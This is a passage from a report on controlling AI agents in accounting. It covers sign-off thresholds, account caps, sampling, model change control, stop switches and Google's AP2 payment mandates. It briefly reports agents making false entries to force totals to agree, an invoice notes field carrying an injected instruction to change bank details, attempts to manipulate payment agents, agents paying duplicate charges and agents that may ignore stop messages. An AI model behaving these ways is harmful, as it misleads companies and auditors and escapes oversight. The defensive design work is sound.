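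*AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026) puts accounts payable accruals in the middle of three risk tiers, the one in which people monitor the process and step in on exceptions. But the highest tier covers anything with a material effect on the accounts, and the distributor's freight accrual could well have one. A company that assigned agents to tiers by task name would review the freight accrual agent too little.

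The next decision is what the agent may change. It needs to read contracts and delivery records and draft entries in two accounts, but not to edit the list of carriers, change payment details or alter its own posting limit. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) recommends the least access the task requires, actions that can be traced and a way for people to shut the agent down. It also warns that shared logins weaken the record of who did what. Uniqus Consultech points out that the usual review of user permissions may miss what an agent can do through its tools. An agent that can't edit the carrier list directly might still change it by calling another program that can.

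Segregation of duties is harder to maintain when several agents work together. One agent could collect the delivery data, a second estimate the costs, a third post the entry and a fourth explain the month's results. Although these roles look separate, KPMG warns that one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it. An error can also pass from one agent to the next, because an agent's task may not include checking another's work. If the first agent misses the fuel surcharges, the second will estimate too little, and the fourth may give the finance chief a plausible but wrong explanation for the low freight cost, such as cheaper fuel.

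COSO's example of an approval control is a reconciliation agent that posts an entry by itself only when its confidence is above a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. The agent sends everything else to a person, with enough context to review it. The threshold works only if someone has measured how often the entries above it are wrong. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but models often make the same errors, so recalculating the amount with fixed rules is a better check wherever a contract sets the price.

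For estimates that need significant judgment, Uniqus Consultech recommends that reviewers write down what they expect before reading the agent's reasons. The distributor's controller could estimate the total from the number of loads and the average bill. If the estimate was $880,000 and the agent had posted $600,000, the controller would have reason to investigate.

Approval can't catch an entry the agent never makes. In COSO's example "The Vanishing Accrual", an AI process accrued expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly cost. If that supplier charged $20,000 a month and billed February through April together at the end of April, the accounts for March 31 would leave out $40,000 of costs, even if every posted entry was right. In COSO's example, staff found the gap by comparing the month's results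 with what they expected. That comparison is a detective control, and under AS 2201 it can count in the company's favor if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

### What evidence to keep

COSO expects a company that relies on an AI system to record the instructions, settings and model version, and how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. Uniqus Consultech also recommends saving the data, the tools used and the approvals for each entry. With these records, the company could list every entry that a faulty model version had posted, which would shorten a restatement.

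Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that Anita Doutt, an SEC official, called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard. A log lets a reviewer retrace an agent's actions, such as which contract it opened and which rate it used. It can't establish why the model chose that rate, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. For a freight accrual, the contract and a recalculation of the amount are stronger evidence than any explanation.

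Most of this detailed advice comes from firms that sell advice on controls: KPMG, EY, Crowe (where Elggren and colleagues work) and Uniqus Consultech. Crowe's article ends by inviting readers to get in touch. These firms benefit when the requirements look demanding. EY's *SEC in Focus* (2026) reports fairly general remarks from SEC staff, who told companies to have a governance structure with the right expertise. But EY elsewhere describes the COSO guidance as "requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments". In its own, milder text, COSO asks for records in proportion to the risk and warns against so much paperwork that the AI no longer saves any work. COSO is not entirely separate from these firms, since one of the guidance's five authors works at EY.

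The advice is still useful where it follows from the law or from how agents fail. Separate logins and saved versions cost little and would help any auditor. A company has more reason to be skeptical when a firm recommends a large program of work for an agent that only drafts entries for a person to check.

### When the model or its instructions change

The distributor's agent can change even if nobody at the company modifies its software. Uniqus Consultech identifies five ways this can happen, and the table applies them to the freight accrual. The example in the last row resembles a case COSO describes, and the others are invented.

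| What changes | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or limits | An employee tells the agent to average the last three bills instead of the last twelve | A second person approves the change after tests |
| Model version | The provider retires the model | The company tests the replacement before using it |
| Memory | The agent applies a correction for one carrier to all of them | The company limits what the agent may learn by itself |
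| The service behind the same model name | The provider alters the model without notice | The company reruns the same test cases regularly |
| Incoming data | A carrier changes its file layout and the fuel surcharges disappear | Software compares totals before and after the transfer |

Before a planned change, the company can run the new version on past months whose correct accruals it knows. It should withhold some of those months from the people who adjust the agent, who might otherwise tune it to them. It should also set the pass mark in advance and weight errors by amount. The new version can then process live data alongside the old one for a few closes, without access to the ledger.

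The timing of a model change also matters for section 404. In Uniqus Consultech's reading, the old and new versions count as separate controls if the model's behavior is central to how an important control works. AS 2201 requires a new control to have operated long enough for the auditor to test it. If the provider replaces the model on December 10, the new version will have handled only December's close when management assesses it. If it fails that close, the company will have no earlier successes to offer as evidence. It would be safer to change models early in the year, or to have people recalculate the accrual until the new version has a track record.

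Regular monitoring limits the damage from unannounced changes. In another COSO example, a supplier's update made an AI tool worse at reading scanned contracts, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours of finding out. But quarterly monitoring found the fault, so it could have run for nearly three months before then, and the exposure formula counts that whole period in the hours until detection.

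The company may have little control over a provider's changes. Many companies rely on SOC 1 reports, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls that are relevant to its customers' accounts. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of an agent built into accounting software. If it doesn't, the company would have to check the agent's output itself, which is work it bought the software partly to avoid.

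### Testing a system whose output varies

A fixed program handles identical items the same way every time, so AS 2201 lets an auditor test it once, establish a baseline and skip the detailed test in later years. This is allowed only if the program has not changed and the controls over program changes work. Auditors often test only one example of each type of transaction.

An agent that gets one accrual in 20 wrong, by contrast, will pass a single test 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 randomly chosen accruals and find no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). That result assumes that errors are independent, and it applies only to the version of the agent tested and the kinds of bills in the sample.

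People don't perform a control the same way every time, so auditors test examples from different times of year. The same approach suits an agent, whose work also varies. However, a provider can replace the model behind every copy of an agent at once, and the company may not notice, as it would if its whole accounts payable team changed overnight. An agent therefore needs strict change control, as software does, in addition to repeated sampling.

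One advantage of agents is that a company can rerun the same 300 test cases on them whenever it likes. Running Claude Fable 5 on the hard tasks in APEX-Accounting cost $32 per task. At that rate, a rerun would cost about $9,600, and routine accruals should cost far less. Elggren and colleagues recommend continuing checks like this over a single validation at the start.

COSO thinks the idea of a "control failure" may have to change. A fixed duplicate check either works or it doesn't, but an agent that gets 99.5% of accruals right may or may not be acceptable, depending on the amounts involved and what other checks catch the errors. COSO expects companies to set acceptable ranges for several measures, including accuracy and how often the model changes. It gives no figures for these ranges, so management and the auditor have to agree on them.

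### How the UK differs

The Financial Reporting Council's UK Corporate Governance Code is looser than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, a listed company's board should declare whether its material controls were effective at the balance sheet date and describe any that were not. Most companies will make their first declarations in 2027. The code covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so it could apply to an agent that never uses the ledger.

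But the board decides which controls are material, and a company may depart from the code if it explains why. The code does not require an auditor's opinion on the controls and has no equivalent of section 906. A UK board that judged its accrual agent unimportant could leave it out of the declaration, and no auditor would have to test that decision. Like section 404, the declaration describes a single date, which is a weakness when a system may change the following week.

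### Whether certification needs new rules

SEC staff think the existing rules are enough for now. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports that Michal Dusza, a deputy to SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl, argued in June 2026 that AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Dusza said that reminders would probably follow over the next few months but did not promise them. In the meantime, Ho points companies to COSO and the SEC's current guidance. Hohl's December statement is subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

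The PCAOB has been slower to act, according to its own members. Its staff published a short paper on generative AI in 2024 that created no new requirements. In PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a board member asks whether the board will lead on AI or "continue to lag behind it". Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) quotes board member Christina Ho calling for clear guidance on validating models. Both sources mainly concern the AI that auditors use themselves. An auditor testing a client's agent still has to work from AS 2201's general principles.

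The case for new rules starts from an assumption behind Sarbanes-Oxley, that a person makes each important decision and can explain it. Sampath argues that an executive needs a reasonable basis for certifying the accounts, and that this basis is weaker when a model produced the number, because nobody can question a model under oath. At one client, an automated system approved payments that met every rule, but it never checked the underlying data, which was wrong. Suppliers were paid too much or too little, and the executive had no basis for those figures other than this control.

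This example supports better controls more than new law. A person could have written the same faulty approval rules, and section 404 already requires management to look for such gaps. Sampath asks companies to design the checks before they deploy AI and does not propose a new certification. An SEC advisory committee has recommended a different reform, standard disclosures about companies' use of AI. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is wary of giving investors too much information.

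The disagreement is about whether certifying a number requires knowing how someone reached it or only having good evidence that it is right. Executives have never known every clerk's reasoning. For the freight accrual, evidence is enough, because the actual bills arrive within weeks and the company can compare them with the estimate. For an estimate of how many customers will never pay, the company may not know the answer for years, and two careful accountants can reach different figures, so much of the evidence is the reasoning behind the estimate. Companies are already beginning to use AI for such estimates, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*.

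Under the current rules, a company can deal with this by having a person make those estimates independently and using the agent's figure only as a comparison. For high-volume work that nobody rechecks item by item, the rules establish who is responsible for an agent's errors, but not how low the error rate must be or how often the company must measure it. PCAOB guidance on testing such systems would help more than a new sentence in the executives' certification.

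## Setting a hard sign-off threshold: a worked design

US rules set no acceptable error rate for AI agents, so each company must choose its own limits. An invented building-supplies wholesaler illustrates what different limits achieve. Its AI agent posts 20,000 entries a month averaging $400, or $8 million in total. The company earns $12 million a year before tax and treats a misstatement of $600,000, or 5% of that profit, as material. A named person must approve any entry above $5,000 before the agent can post it.

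### What the threshold stops and what it misses

About 200 entries a month are above $5,000, which is only 1% of the entries but a quarter of the money. Suppose the agent overlooks the decimal point in a $6,400.00 repair bill and drafts an expense of $640,000. If posted, that entry would understate profit by more than $600,000. Because it is above the threshold, it must wait for sign-off, and a reviewer who opens the bill should notice the error at once.

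A mapping error, in which the agent sends one type of bill to the wrong account, is much harder to notice. Suppliers charge the wholesaler for pallet hire, and the agent starts recording these bills as refundable deposits (an asset) instead of as an expense. The mistake affects 5% of entries, or 1,000 a month at about $400 each, so it leaves about $400,000 of costs out of the income statement every month. Every entry is far below $5,000, so nobody reviews them, and the total passes $600,000 halfway through the second month.

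Agents may well choose the wrong account more often than the wrong amount. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on 118 cryptocurrency transactions that seven organizations had already recorded. In each model's best attempt out of three, the amounts matched the organization's entry 97.8% of the time on average, but the most important account matched only 56.3%. A typical task offered 569 accounts to choose from. Some mismatches may not be errors, because the organization's choice isn't always the only defensible one. Even so, a threshold on amounts checks the part of an entry that models usually get right.

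Large errors can also escape review when an agent splits a bill into smaller entries, such as three entries of $4,000 for a $12,000 bill. This happens whether or not the agent has a good reason for the split. Software should therefore add up entries with the same supplier and invoice number before applying the threshold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that a series of payments can break the intended limit even though each payment follows the rules.

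### A cap on each account

The wholesaler therefore adds a second hard limit. Once the agent has posted $50,000 to any one account without review, further entries to that account wait for a person's sign-off. If nothing else posts to refundable deposits, the cap stops the pallet error after 125 entries of $400 each. At 1,000 wrong entries a month, that takes just under four days. The misstatement at that point is one-twelfth of the material amount, and every entry the reviewer opens is wrong in the same way.

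Genuine entries in the same account also count toward the cap, so it stops the account sooner. If the wholesaler also pays $100,000 a month in real deposits, the account reaches the $50,000 cap after three days, with $40,000 of errors in it. But the cap would also stop the account twice a month even if there were no errors.

Busy accounts need a different limit. Suppose the inbound freight account normally receives $30,000 in charges a day. A $50,000 cap would interrupt it 18 times a month, but a daily limit of $36,000 would rarely interrupt it if the volume is steady. If the pallet bills went to this account by mistake, they would add about $13,000 a day and exceed the limit on the first day. An error of $5,000 a day would stay under the limit and become material after four months. Accounts payable can't have a useful cap because nearly every purchase passes through it, so the company has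 to rely on comparing it with suppliers' statements.

The running total should reset to zero only after a person has reviewed the entries. If it reset every month, an error of $49,000 a month would never reach the cap but would total $588,000 after a year. Errors spread over many accounts can grow even larger before reaching a cap. If the agent spread $400,000 of errors a month evenly over 40 otherwise unused accounts, no account would reach its cap until the end of the fifth month, by which time the errors would total $2 million.

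Several copies of an agent can also exceed a cap by checking it at the same moment. If $5,000 remains under the cap, ten copies could each pass the check for a $5,000 payment and send $50,000 in total. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a spending ledger that prevents this by reserving the money before each payment attempt. If someone withdraws the agent's permission partway through, the money stays reserved because the payment may already be on its way.

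### Speed limits and triggers that ignore the amount

The agent posts about 28 entries an hour if it works around the clock. A hard limit of 60 an hour would leave room for busy periods. If a fault made the agent post the same $400 entry ten times a second, the total would reach $600,000 in two and a half minutes. The hourly limit would stop the agent after six seconds and $24,000, even if the entries went to different accounts. It wouldn't stop the pallet error, because the agent posts those entries at its normal speed.

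*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination for agents that trade shares. It limits the value of each order, the number of orders in a period, total exposure and daily loss. A bookkeeping agent has no daily loss to measure, because nobody knows what an error cost until somebody finds it.

Some entries should wait for a person whatever their size:

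- **New supplier:** a false supplier can send many small bills.
- **Changed bank details:** every later payment goes to the new account. At $4,000 a week, a thief would receive $52,000 in three months without reaching the threshold.
- **Closed period:** the entry changes figures the company has already reported.
- **Manual adjustment:** no invoice or other outside document supports the amount, so a reviewer has to ask for the reason. The false entries that agents made in AccountingBench to force totals to agree were of this kind.

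Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money to the wrong place?* (2026) recommends confirming new suppliers and changed bank details through a separate channel, no matter who or what made the request. Its example is an invoice whose notes field contains an instruction for the agent to update the supplier's bank account. Eftsure sells payment checks, but the advice is also sensible for requests from people.

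Repeated charges should also trigger sign-off. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), 12 models bought data from simulated sellers, some of which asked for payment a second time. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The charges could be as small as a tenth of a cent, far below any sensible threshold, but ordinary software can find repeats by comparing each request with earlier receipts.

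Too many triggers can leave reviewers checking large numbers of correct entries. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) notes that the tests auditors use to pick out unusual entries can produce many false positives, depending on the criteria. If the wholesaler also held every entry for a round amount, and these made up 4% of entries, reviewers would get 800 more entries a month, four times as many as the $5,000 threshold sends them.

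### Sampling below the threshold

Small entries that don't break any limit still need some checking. Each day, software picks ten of the agent's entries below $5,000, and a person reads each bill and chooses an account before seeing the agent's choice. At two minutes each, 300 entries take ten hours a month. The entries have already posted, so sampling doesn't delay them.

The software should give large entries a better chance of selection than small ones, for example by picking in proportion to the amount, as auditors often do. Entries below $5,000 total $6 million a month, so each pick would have a 1 in 120 chance of finding an error worth $50,000 a month. The chance that 300 picks all miss it is (119/120)³⁰⁰, or about 8%, whether the error consists of 125 entries of $400 or 25 entries of $2,000. If every entry had the same chance of selection, the sample would miss all 25 of the $2,000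 entries 68% of the time.

Each pick has a 1 in 15 chance of being a pallet bill, so the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one within three days, before the $50,000 cap takes effect. If reviewers miss half of the errors in the bills they check, the chance of finding the problem in that time falls to 64%. Sampling would also reveal the errors scattered over 40 accounts, which the cap misses for months. The sample can't include a bill that the agent never recorded, and it is unlikely to include one recorded as $40 instead of $4,000.

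### How much work each threshold creates

Reviewers catch more large errors with a lower threshold, but they have more to read. For the table, we assume a plausible spread of amounts for the wholesaler, five minutes per review and one reviewer with 126 hours a month for this work.

| Threshold | Entries held per month | Share of value reviewed | Review time | Average time to approval | Entries at the limit that add up to $600,000 |
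|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50 | 12% | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 60 |
| $5,000 | 200 | 25% | 17 hours | 6 minutes | 120 |
| $1,000 | 1,500 | 58% | 125 hours | 10.5 hours | 600 |
| $500 | 3,500 | 75% | 292 hours | the queue keeps growing | 1,200 |

The average time to approval comes from a standard formula for queues:

**time to approval = review time ÷ (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use)**

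The formula assumes that entries arrive at random during working hours and that some reviews take much longer than others. At a $1,000 threshold, the reviewer is busy 99% of the time, so any slow review delays the entries behind it, and the average wait is nearly two working days. A second reviewer would cut that to about seven minutes. The formula leaves out nights and weekends, and the wait would be longer at the end of the month, when entries tend to arrive together.

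Most ledger entries can wait two days without harm, but late payments can cost money. Bills between $1,000 and $5,000 total $2.6 million a month. If the delay made the wholesaler miss a 2% prompt-payment discount on a tenth of that amount, it would lose $5,200 a month. The lower threshold would reduce the largest possible error in one unreviewed entry from $5,000 to $1,000.

None of the four thresholds would stop the pallet error, because each bill is for $400. The company would have to set the threshold below $400 to catch it, and then review thousands of entries a month. Sampling ten entries a day would probably reveal the same error within three days. It makes more sense to keep the threshold at $5,000 and spend the time on caps and samples.

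### Why the agent should draft and software should post

A $5,000 limit in the wholesaler's ledger would apply to every amount the agent enters. If the wholesaler instead told the agent to ask before posting anything above $5,000, the agent could lose that instruction, as Summer Yue's did when software summarized a long session. Neither approach would catch a misread amount, such as a $640,000 bill entered as $640.

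Agents also differ greatly in how carefully they handle money. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three of the 12 models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. Each model did each task only once, with very small budgets. Still, a company that switched to a cheaper model could get a much less careful one, and only limits outside the model would stay the same.

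*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed people's attempts to talk payment agents into forbidden transfers. A forbidden transfer went through in 140 of 76,842 runs, but in none of the 69,297 runs where each payment first had to pass a fixed software check. Uchibeke's company sells such a check, and the experiment tested deliberate manipulation in a simulated bank, not accounting mistakes.

The safest arrangement separates drafting from posting. The agent's login can create a draft but not post it. A small fixed program tests the draft against every limit, then posts it or places it in a person's queue. The agent can't change the program, its limits or the running totals. This is segregation of duties with ordinary software checking the agent's work, which avoids the risk of two AI models making the same mistake.

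*Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an approved supplier. The agent may also propose paying $50,000 to a new supplier, but it can't send the money until two people approve. Their approval covers only that payment, so the agent's own limits stay the same afterward.

Approval has to apply to exactly what the reviewer saw. Under the design in *AI-GRACE* (2026), the client approves the payee, account, amount, currency and date on the bank's own screen, and any change requires a new approval. *TrustBound* applies the same principle to prices. If a signed checkout is for $200 but a separate message gives the amount as $1, the software rejects the payment. The wholesaler's program should likewise take the amount from the draft entry, never from the agent's description of it.

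### The stop switch

A person who finds the pallet error needs a switch that stops the agent quickly. The switch should block new postings and hold any payments that haven't left the bank. It should work by removing the agent's access, since an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. The company should also decide who can use the switch at night, because the agent keeps working then.

Staff then have to reverse the incorrect entries. If every entry records the agent's login, the model version and the rule or precedent it used, software can list all 125 pallet bills and draft a reversing entry for each. A person should approve the reversals as one batch, after checking that the list contains no genuine deposits. Reversing an entry twice would create a new error of the same size, so the software should mark each original as reversed.

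Payments need more care because the company may not get them back. The wholesaler could hold each payment to a new supplier for a day before sending it, which gives the sample and the daily checks time to find a mistake. An urgent payment could skip the delay if a person approved it.

### Limits in accounting software

Companies can already build part of this design with standard software. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in its Business Central accounting system that reads suppliers' invoices and drafts entries but never posts them. A person must approve every draft and every new supplier. The agent has its own login, and an administrator can switch it off. It handles at most 100 emails a day and skips any with more than ten attachments, so it can't process more than 1,000 invoices a day. Microsoft presents this as a technical limitation, but it also controls how fast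 the agent can work.

Requiring approval for every draft is the strictest option, and it suits a small business. For the wholesaler, reviewing 20,000 drafts at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a month, or 14 reviewers with 126 hours each. A single reviewer would have about 23 seconds per draft.

Many approval rules apply to single amounts. In an example from Oracle's *Create Journal Approval Rules*, a batch of entries posts automatically if its largest journal is 500 or less, needs one approval if the largest is above 500, and needs two if it is 10,000 or more. These numbers only illustrate how to set up a rule, but a company that copied them would post a batch of 1,000 pallet bills at $400 each, $400,000 in total, without review and miss the whole error.

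Workday's *Create Account Control Rules* explains how to set a different threshold for each ledger account. The wholesaler could use this to require approval for every entry to a sensitive account, such as refundable deposits. But the threshold applies to each journal line, not to the account's running total.

These settings can leave gaps. Sage Intacct's *Field descriptions* lists an option that lets people approve their own entries, which a company should turn off for any login an agent uses. Oracle's *Considerations for Defining Journal Approval Rules* advises against ledger approval for entries that come from a subledger, a detailed record such as the list of supplier invoices, because the entries can get stuck. They should be approved in the subledger instead. If a company's agent works in the invoice system, a limit set in the general ledger may therefore never apply to it.

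Other products cover more of the design. A banking add-on for Business Central from 365 business development lets a company base approval on the total of a payment batch and won't send the batch while approval is pending. Fenwick's *Advanced Approvals* adds approval for suppliers' bank accounts. Dakota, a payment service, limits the amount and number of an agent's payments in a period, for each payee and for the agent as a whole. It also counts payments scheduled but not yet sent.

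The way software combines limits also matters. *AESP* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents' payments in which an action goes ahead if any one of the agent's policies permits it. This is convenient for granting separate permissions, such as one for each supplier, but the wholesaler's entries should have to pass every limit. Otherwise, a $400 pallet bill would go through because it is under the $5,000 threshold, even after the account has reached its cap.

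### Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for shopping agents to prove that they have permission to pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a person can approve a particular purchase or approve limits in advance and let the agent buy within them. The permission is a digitally signed record called a mandate. The companies that handle the payment check the mandate with fixed software, even if they use AI for other work.

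AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits similar to the wholesaler's, including a maximum for each payment, a list of allowed payees, a total budget and a limit on how often the agent may pay. The budget applies to the running total, so if it is $50,000 and the agent has already spent $48,700, a payment of $1,200 passes and one of $1,400 fails.

A written budget protects the user only if someone tracks spending against it. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose software checks agents' payments, says in its documentation that it records AP2 budgets but does not yet enforce them. A company should test whether a budget is enforced before relying on it, for example by deliberately trying to exceed a small one.

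The signature also can't show that the agent chose the right purchase. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, point out that someone can mislead the agent with false catalog data before anyone signs, and the resulting mandate will still be valid. They identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight high in at least one type of set-up. They found no complete public deployment and built their own test system instead, so there was little practical experience of how the limits work.

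*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards body BIAN, criticizes AP2 for having no quick way to withdraw an agent's permission and no record of the policy that allowed a payment. BIAN is promoting its own protocol, and the criticism uses terms from AP2's first version. AP2 version 0.2 recommends that permissions given in advance expire as soon as the task allows, and in one of its examples they last an hour. Expiry limits the damage but stops an agent more slowly than immediately withdrawing its permission would.

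AP2 provides evidence when a user disputes a payment, but it doesn't decide the dispute. Luitel (2026) notes in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that the protocol doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

AP2 would not help with the pallet error, even if every participant enforced its limits. The wholesaler pays the right supplier the right amount, and the mistake is only in how it records the payment. A company therefore needs limits in both its payment system and its ledger.

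### Whether limits cancel out the savings

Checking an agent's work can use up the time the agent saves. Whether it does depends on the numbers, which are fairly favorable for the wholesaler.

| Control | Items per month | Time per item | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries above $5,000 | 200 | 5 minutes | 17 |
| Accounts that reach $50,000 | up to 120 | 40 minutes, to read 20 entries | 80 |
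| New suppliers and changed bank details | 52 | 15 minutes | 13 |
| Closed periods and manual adjustments | 60 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Random sample | 300 | 2 minutes | 10 |
| Total | | | 125 |

At five minutes per entry, clerks would need about 1,670 hours to prepare the 20,000 entries, so the checks use up 7.5% of the time the agent saves. At two minutes per entry, the share would be 19%. The agent would still save most of the work, though perhaps less than a supplier might claim.

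The $50,000 cap takes by far the most review time of any control. Raising it to $100,000 would halve the number of stops and cut the total from 125 hours a month to 85. At 125 hours, the reviewer would be almost fully occupied and a long queue would build up. With the higher cap, the pallet error could run for 250 entries and seven and a half days, but it would still be only a sixth of the material amount, and sampling would probably catch it before then.

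The company can relax its limits further as evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues recommend giving each model authority according to its measured performance. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes removing review from a type of action after N correct results in a row, with any rejection setting the count back to zero. If each result is correct with probability p, the expected number of human approvals is:

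**(1 − pᴺ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pᴺ)**

Suppose the company sets N at 299, enough to be 95% confident of an error rate below 1%. An agent that gets one entry in 1,000 wrong would need about 350 approvals on average to reach 299 in a row. One that gets one in 100 wrong would need about 1,900, and the extra approvals are useful because its error rate isn't below 1%. The company can collect 350 approvals for pallet bills within two weeks, but it may never collect that many for lawsuit settlements, so a person should keep approving those. The company should restart the count whenever the model changes.

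The objection is stronger if reviewers approve entries without opening the bills, because the 125 hours then achieve very little. The company should therefore keep testing its reviewers with planted errors every month.

There is little direct evidence that sign-off thresholds reduce misstatements by AI agents. The software manuals explain how to set limits but report no results, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues and Uchibeke measured payments in artificial settings. None of these sources compared a company's books before and after it set a limit, or measured how many wrong entries reviewers released. The wholesaler's results depend on invented amounts, a steady error rate and reviewers who recognize most mistakes.

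A company could test its sign-off limits by replaying a past month with known errors and recording the dollar value of the errors each limit stops. To find out whether the limits keep working, it would have to randomly assign different thresholds to similar accounts for several closes. An accountant who doesn't know the thresholds would then check a sample from each account, and the company would compare the errors, delays and review hours.
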